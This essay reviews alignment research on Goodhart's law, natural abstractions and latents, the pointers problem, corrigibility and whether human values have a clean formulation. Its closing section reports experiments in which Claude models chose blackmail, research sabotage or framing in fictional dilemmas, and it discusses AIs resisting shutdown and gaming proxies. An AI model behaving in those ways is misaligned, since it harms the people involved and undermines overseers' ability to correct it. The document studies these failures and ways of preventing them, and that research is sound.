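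Both proposals could fail as proxies do. A translation could be accurate in ordinary situations but wrong in the unusual ones that a powerful optimiser brings about. Demski's proposal relies on human beliefs about which models are good, and an AI could influence those beliefs. He suggested that an AI should treat all feedback as a proxy, never as the final standard, so that feedback could also correct how the AI interprets earlier feedback. An AI that has learned to think this way has no incentive to satisfy any one measure literally, but it is hard to confirm from the feedback that an AI has learned this.

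So being indirect is not enough for a pointer to avoid Goodhart's law. The correspondence has to hold in the states that optimisation produces, as Wentworth also requires of a True Name. A pointer does, however, remove the need to list everything people value in advance.

### Natural abstractions

Wentworth hopes to find correspondences that hold because of how the world is, regardless of who observes it. He set out the idea in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). A natural abstraction is a concept that many different learners would arrive at because it summarises real structure in the world. A gear contains a huge number of moving atoms, but one needs only its angle of rotation to predict the rest of the gearbox. In a box of gas, collisions between molecules quickly amplify any uncertainty about their positions and speeds. Soon any observer, even a superintelligence, can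 base predictions only on quantities that the collisions leave unchanged, such as the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume.

The hypothesis is that for most physical systems, a short summary contains everything relevant to distant parts of the world, that these summaries are the concepts people ordinarily use, and that a wide variety of minds learn roughly the same ones. If all three claims hold for the things people value, a better world-model would usually still contain those things, and Wentworth's dilemma would mostly disappear. He presented the hypothesis as an empirical claim that nobody yet had the tools to test.

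Some evidence supports convergence. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell (2025) point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have identified most of the candidate meanings before hearing the word. Neural networks also seem to contain many concepts that humans can recognise. But different models can make identical predictions with completely different internal structures, so agreement in practice doesn't guarantee convergence. Wentworth and Lorell asked what would guarantee it.

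Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and each uses latent variables to explain how the parts are connected. Wentworth and Lorell assume that both sets of latents satisfy mediation, which means that X₁ and X₂ are independent given the latents. Alice wants to be certain that Bob's latents determine hers, whichever ones he uses. Wentworth and Lorell proved that she can be certain if and only if her latents also satisfy redundancy, which means that X₁ alone determines them and so does X₂ alone. Latents that satisfy both conditions are called natural latents.

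For example, suppose two newspapers both print the result of the same coin toss, and each also prints the result of its own private toss. Alice's latent is the shared toss. It satisfies redundancy because either newspaper reveals it, and it satisfies mediation because the private tosses are unrelated. The two newspapers must also be independent given any latent that Bob might use. Since both contain the shared toss, that toss must be independent of itself given Bob's latent, which is possible only if his latent determines the result.

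If Alice had used the whole first newspaper as her latent, mediation would still hold. But Bob could use the second newspaper as his and know nothing about the first one's private toss. The same argument proves the "only if" half of the theorem in general. Bob can always use X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent, so Alice's latent must be recoverable from each.

The result also holds approximately. In the paper's worked example, Carol has a coin of unknown bias, with every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely, and flips it in two batches of 1,000. One batch almost always reveals which side came up more often in the other, leaving an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty. The theorem then guarantees that somebody who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority side.

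### How far the guarantee reaches

A natural latent does not always exist. Suppose two thermometers each read "hot" or "cold" equally often and agree 90% of the time. Neither reading determines the other, so a constant is the only thing one can recover with certainty no matter which thermometer one reads. A constant does not explain why the readings tend to agree, so this pair has no exact natural latent. Temperature, however, is very nearly a natural latent for a gas at equilibrium. Any sizeable chunk of the gas reveals it, and given the temperature, the details of distant chunks are almost independent.

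The theorem also requires Alice and Bob to make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and small disagreements can matter a great deal. Wentworth and Lorell gave an example in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024). A channel takes in a million random bits. One agent is almost sure that the output copies the input, but allows a chance of about one in a quadrillion (2⁻⁵⁰) that the output is unrelated noise. The other agent assigns the reverse probabilities. About 50 bits of evidence could move either agent to the other's view, yet the first has an approximate natural latent containing a million bits and the second has one containing no information.

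One reader doubted that this was a defect, because a short scientific paper can rightly change how researchers divide up a whole system. That is a fair defence of the mathematics, but it offers little reassurance to someone hoping to translate between a human and an AI that has read far more papers. Wentworth and Lorell found a partial repair: constructing the latents in a particular way limits the mismatch between them. The limit they proved gets worse as the number of variables grows. In 2025, Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood showed that a separate proof about latents of this kind was wrong. Lorell replaced it with one that measures error differently, in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*. The mistake did not affect the newspaper argument above.

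A bigger limitation for Goodhart's law is that the approximate guarantee bounds only average uncertainty, and a small average error does not protect against strong optimisation. Bob's latent could leave one bit of Alice's latent undecided in one situation out of a million, and an AI that used the translation as its goal could seek out that situation. An exact natural latent does not have this problem within the situations both agents consider possible, but Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the interesting cases are usually approximate.

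Even a perfect translation would solve only part of the pointers problem. The theorem guarantees that a translation exists, but it doesn't provide a way to find it inside a neural network or ensure that the AI will care about the translated variable. In *The Plan* (2025), Wentworth described natural latents as major progress, with more work remaining. They help identify which information a high-level concept must carry, but are much less useful for working out how a mind represents it or what laws connect one concept to another. Wentworth plans to understand these things well enough to look through an AI's internal concepts for a good target, and then redirect the AI's search towards it. Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan had already criticised the progress of this research and its relevance to alignment in *Natural Abstractions* (2023).

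The examples so far are also mostly physical. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) criticises Wentworth and Lorell for returning repeatedly to gases, dogs and trees, and very rarely discussing concepts like friendship, loyalty or goodness. A reader of Wentworth's plan raised the related objection that love and humour may be natural concepts for a human mind but not for an AI with a different architecture.

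## Whether human values have a formulation to find

Physicists found a formulation of force, and Shannon found one of information, but human values seem much less likely to have one. They differ between people and change over a lifetime, and evolution and culture produced them without a plan. Wentworth answers that something complicated can have a simple pointer, and he gives the value of a nail as an example.

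A nail's quality depends on the wood, the load, the weather and what the carpenter is building. The Soviet planners never captured this in a quota, yet people in market economies can easily buy good nails. Wentworth credits competition and reputation. A factory that made thumbtacks would lose its customers to one that made useful nails, so nobody has to define a useful nail. He calls a competitive market with reputations a True Name for a pointer to nail value, because economists have a mathematical theory of such markets and so know when they will fail.

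For example, suppose a factory can earn a profit of 1 every year by selling sound nails, or 5 in a single year by selling brittle nails that look sound, after which nobody buys from it again. If the factory has a probability p of surviving from each year to the next, honesty earns it 1 + p + p² + … = 1/(1 − p) on average. This is more than 5 when p is above 0.8. So reputation keeps the factory honest only if its chance of closing in any year is below 20%.

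Charlie Steiner, another alignment researcher, objected that a nail factory's revenue tracks the quality of its nails only under conditions close to today's. A very clever owner, an irrational economy or too many new technologies would break the link. He was willing to grant that human values had some equally neat measure, but expected it to fail in the same circumstances. Wentworth replied that his claim was about the whole market mechanism and that he had never claimed revenue was robust. He added that the theory already identifies a clever owner and an irrational economy as conditions under which it fails.

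Wentworth is right that knowing the limits of a pointer is valuable. But a powerful AI would resemble the clever owner, so Steiner's objection applies to the case that matters most. Markets also take customers' wants as given, but an AI that could change what people want would find them easy to satisfy. The nail example is good evidence that a complicated value can have a simple pointer, but weak evidence that such a pointer could withstand an optimiser much more capable than the people it serves.

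Wentworth accepts that alignment might succeed without a theory, just as people made good nails long before anyone had a theory of markets. He points out that the one-time pad, which encrypts a message with a random key as long as the message, looked secure before anyone could prove it. But people also got markets and encryption wrong many times because they didn't know which details mattered. For instance, someone who uses the same pad twice lets an eavesdropper cancel out the key by combining the two encrypted messages.

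### Messy values or messy models

Steiner thought that even the pointer to human values would be messy. He regards some of his intuitions as real values and others as biases, and knows no clean rule for telling them apart. Wentworth answered that the distinction would look messy to anyone who had not yet found the right formulation, so looking messy is little evidence either way. He had made this mistake as an undergraduate in systems biology, when he told his advisor that some of their research goals were unrealistic because biology was inherently messy, and he now thinks he was completely wrong.

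A reader worried that this made the claim impossible to refute, since one could always blame apparent messiness on a poor model. Wentworth had said that it would count against him if many capable people failed to find a formulation despite strong incentives. But if the skill is as rare as he thinks, the failures so far are weak evidence. That is reasonable, but it leaves his optimism about values resting mostly on analogies with other fields.

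Wentworth offered a more tentative argument that nothing is messy in the relevant sense, because whatever lacks simple structure behaves like noise. If any of billions of butterflies could redirect a hurricane, someone who watched a million of them but missed a few dozen would learn almost nothing about the hurricane's path. The best forecast would be a simple probability distribution. Steiner replied that living things are different, because they have many small parts that do important local jobs. He compared the possibilities to the results of compressing a file from a billion bits to 100 million. The compressed file might be a few neat patterns plus noise, or a tangle in which changing a few bits changes everything.

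Wentworth pointed out that if nobody can compress the file further, the remaining 100 million bits are random. They are random in the technical sense, but random details can still matter. A password can be random, and one wrong character will lock its owner out. If people's values similarly depend on arbitrary details of their history, any short formula for those values will leave out things people care about. A short pointer could still work if it led an AI to the people themselves for the details.

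### Whether there is one target

Steiner also denies that there is a single set of true values for a pointer to pick out. People are physical systems, and reading values off them requires choices, such as which atoms count as part of the person and what to do when the person says different things at different times. Suppose somebody plans every Sunday to exercise and skips it every Monday. One could model them as valuing health but having a weak will, or as valuing comfort and enjoying making plans. Both models fit the behaviour, and Steiner argues in *Goodhart: Endgame* that both can be acceptable and that it would be a mistake to treat them as rival guesses about a hidden truth.

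In that case, Goodhart's law can't describe the gap between a proxy and the true values, so Steiner reinterprets it as describing gaps between different sets of inferred values. The 2ε bound on the loss from a uniformly close proxy is still useful. If two acceptable models of a person never differ by more than 1 point on familiar options, an AI that picks the best familiar option according to one model loses at most 2 points according to the other, so it doesn't need to determine which model is right.

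In very unfamiliar situations, models of a person disagree. Steiner thinks the idea that the person has preferences at all breaks down there, and he does not think there is a hidden ideal to find. He therefore wants AI systems to be cautious about pushing the world into such situations and to learn how people want to be modelled.

One reader thought Steiner's arguments showed only that true values would be hard to infer, not that they don't exist. The reader added that if they don't exist, aligning an AI becomes harder or at least different, since Goodhart's law already causes trouble when there is a right answer. Another reader objected that sometimes every option is unfamiliar, especially if people want AI to invent new technologies. This objection seems more serious for Steiner's approach, because staying close to the familiar could mean giving up much of what people want AI for. Steiner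 also lists comparing preferences across different world-models as an unsolved problem, so he still faces the ontology mismatch at the centre of the pointers problem.

A group is even less likely to have a single target. Suppose Ann ranks three policies A, B, C, while Bill ranks them B, C, A and Cara ranks them C, A, B. By two votes to one, the group prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, so it has no best policy. A participant in the discussion of Wentworth's post cited results of this kind, but still expected robust definitions of something like collective values to exist. They thought whoever found one would probably have to rename it, because the original idea contained mistakes.

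### Deciding what to do with inconsistent preferences

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI that resembles the human brain, agreed that it is easy to point at his preferences as a whole by just saying "Steve's preferences right now". But these preferences contradict each other, are easy to manipulate and may involve things that don't exist. Deciding what an AI should do with them is a normative question, which people would have to answer using the same messy preferences. If the AI asks Byrnes, he may give an answer he would later regret. If it aims for whatever he will endorse in hindsight, it could brainwash him.

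A reader suggested a compromise in which the AI imagines things Byrnes might do, predicts how much he would approve of each one now and afterwards, and recommends the one whose lower score is highest. This rules out crude brainwashing, because a plan that scores 6 now and 7 afterwards would beat one that scores 3 now and 10 afterwards. But the reader admitted that a series of reasonable-looking steps could still turn Byrnes into a different person who approved of them all. Byrnes suspected, with low confidence, that any version without the flaws would be rather messy.

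Byrnes has since extended the argument to alternatives such as corrigibility, which is roughly an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. Wentworth had suggested that people might not need a True Name for values if they had one for corrigibility. An AI that talks people out of shutting it down is not corrigible, so the concept depends on a distinction between manipulating people and advising them. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026), Byrnes argues that people draw this distinction using an incoherent picture of free will. If Bob lies to you about what a button does and you press it, you attribute the action to Bob's will and not to yours, as if wills had no causes. An AI that understood people very well would see that everything they want has causes, including what the AI tells them, and the distinction might no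 longer constrain it.

Byrnes reviewed the proposed replacements and found none he could use. Penalising an AI for any change in what people want would also penalise it for telling them relevant facts. An AI indifferent to what people end up believing would be less prone to manipulate them, but he doubts it could explain anything difficult, since a good teacher notices confusion and works to clear it up. His current guess is that manipulation, corrigibility and related concepts have no True Names, or none that would help with alignment.

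Wentworth replied that a general intelligence probably has to divide problems into subproblems. If the part of a mind working on one subproblem could take over the parts working on others, the mind would rarely finish anything complicated. So any capable mind must have some way to stop its parts from manipulating each other, and different minds may converge on the same method. He called this argument "frustratingly non-constructive", because it gives reason to think a True Name exists without showing what it is.

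Byrnes answered that a person drying a sweater before going out simply keeps the evening in the back of their mind. Wentworth replied that people often do lose track of the larger goal. Another participant said that brains mostly handle subgoals one at a time. A defender of Wentworth thought this still left something to explain, since someone who needs to buy food might set a reminder but would not consider making themselves vomit to get hungrier and buy more.

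The argument gives some reason to expect a general solution to interference within a mind, but it is less clear that the solution would also work between an AI and a person. The parts of a mind serve a shared purpose that can settle their conflicts, whereas people are often still working out what they want. Byrnes had made a similar point against the hope that an AI would learn to respect human agency by protecting its own. An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips has an obvious reason to resist changes to that goal, and never has to work out which changes would be improvements.

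### Values as something other than a score

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, questions whether a person contains any quantity that an AI could safely maximise. He describes values as influences on decisions. Someone who values candy might reach for it when they see it, plan to buy some when they are hungry, and salivate when they hear the word. They would still value candy if they stopped salivating. Nothing in their brain computes a score whose maximum is a future full of candy. An AI that searched for whatever made the relevant neurons fire most strongly would probably find a bizarre stimulus rather than candy.

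Turner also denies that alignment requires a way of grading plans that is robust to all optimisation. He imagines a mother who can make her child care either about how she grades his work or about working hard. In the first case, the child benefits from any plan that she overrates, so she must correctly grade every plan he could think of. In the second, he has no reason to look for plans that would fool him, since they would lead him to work less hard. Similarly, an AI that wanted diamonds would avoid thoughts that might trick it into making fewer of them.

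This is a good reason to doubt that optimisation pressure always falls on an agent's own values, but it doesn't show that slightly wrong values are safe. Turner says that two students will probably both do well at school even if one cares a bit more about grades and the other about learning. But if they could rewrite the school's records, that difference might matter a great deal. Turner accepts that a superintelligence with irrelevant values would be deadly, and that his account of how to train the right values leaves open questions. So he and Wentworth still need to know how accurate the trained values must be.

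### Alignment by default

In *Alignment By Default* (2020), Wentworth describes one way training might produce the right values without anyone writing them down. He starts with a system that learns only to predict the world. A perfect simulation of every molecule in a person would contain that person's values, but nobody could easily locate them. Concepts are easier to locate in trained neural networks, which often represent a concept such as "tree" with a single neuron or a simple combination of neurons. Wentworth gave a 70% chance that many kinds of predictive system would develop a similarly simple representation of human values.

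Developers then train the system further on labels that indicate what people want. The labels are a flawed proxy for human values. But the system already has a model of those values, which Wentworth calls "a proxy for our proxy", and using it may be easier than learning the labels' flaws.

This works only if the labels are good enough to favour human values over other targets, but not so informative that the system learns to predict the labelling process instead. Suppose "this is good" and "the labeller will call this good" differ in one case out of a thousand. With 500 labels, there is about a 61% chance that no example distinguishes them, and the system may settle on whichever is simpler for it to learn. With 10,000 labels, about ten examples will favour predicting the labeller. Wentworth warned that there might be no amount of data that works.

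Assuming the simple representation exists, he gave this stage a 10–20% chance of success. Multiplying by the 70% chance that it exists gives 7–14%, in line with his overall estimate of about 10%. He thought the long-term chance was perhaps half that. The main failure he expected was that developers would keep whichever systems seemed to behave well, and so select for looking aligned. If the approach worked, the AI could help design its successors without passing on a distorted version of human values, but nobody could be sure that it had worked.

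These figures are from 2020 and may not reflect his current view. He later said nearly everyone had misread the claim behind the 70%. He had meant that the things people care about, such as trees, cars and other people, are natural abstractions, and he raised his estimate for this to at least 85%. He was less sure about values themselves, which vary much more between cultures than the concept of a tree does. The misreading is understandable, since the original post applied the 70% to a simple representation of human values.

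The distinction weakens the case for a True Name of human values. Two people can share the concept of liberty and still disagree about how much safety to give up for it. An AI that shared all their concepts would still have to learn how people weigh them. One reviewer of the post similarly argued that an AI with a good predictive model would need less data to learn human values, but would still need some, and that this data could mislead it.

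Nate Soares, who had pursued a similar idea at MIRI, doubted that Wentworth's mathematics was good enough to identify natural abstractions. He examined a theorem describing which information about a system remains relevant far away, and found that it applied only to systems with infinitely many variables. But he wanted to understand concepts like "window", and there are only finitely many windows. He thought someone could probably repair the theorem. Wentworth and Lorell's later result on natural latents needs only two variables and has an approximate version, so it avoids this particular objection.

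Soares also rejected Wentworth's claim that markets are a better model of intelligence than single agents because they pass up certain gains. Suppose someone offers a trade in which Alice loses $1 and Bob gains $3, and then another in which Alice gains $3 and Bob loses $1. Alice would veto the first and Bob the second, although accepting both would leave each of them $2 better off. Soares replied that sufficiently capable traders would agree to accept both, and Wentworth seemed to change his mind. These criticisms are a reason to check Wentworth's technical claims carefully, but they concern his tools for finding a formulation more than whether one exists.

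### Evidence from trained models

Recent experiments give some idea of how far trained values generalise. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested versions of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, on fictional dilemmas in which it could pursue a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in very similar dilemmas reduced this only to 15%. When the examples also included explicit ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of 85 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) lowered it to about 1%.

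They got the same improvement from just 3 million tokens of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives thoughtful advice. These conversations were much less like the test, and the model trained on them also did better on a broader audit of behaviour. Quality mattered a great deal. Without a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should act, the rate was 19%. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut blackmail from 65% to 19%, though the stories did not target blackmail.

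It is encouraging that so little advice changed behaviour in such different situations. The model may already have had a concept of good conduct that the training taught it to use, much as *Alignment By Default* suggests. But *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning can adopt different values if they were earlier trained on documents describing different intended values. So the fine-tuning examples alone do not determine what a model learns, and its earlier training may not lead it to a single natural concept of human values.

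None of these experiments tests Wentworth's claim directly. Researchers wrote the dilemmas, and no powerful optimiser searched for situations in which the model's values differ from people's. The constitution is also one company's attempt to describe good behaviour, so a model could follow it perfectly and still inherit its mistakes. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cannot rule out harmful behaviour in other situations.

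Later evidence from Anthropic is less encouraging. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This suggests a problem with current training methods, but it is only weak evidence against a True Name for values, because training could fail even if one exists.

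A more direct test would be to find a model's internal representation of human values, optimise hard for it and see whether the results were still good. Wentworth hoped in 2020 that researchers might find such a representation by studying the insides of neural networks, though he said nobody knew what kind of mathematical object to look for. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand these networks completely but has shifted towards work that could improve safety within about 18 months. The team made this change partly because newer models can solve harder problems without writing down their reasoning, so researchers need other ways to notice when something is wrong.
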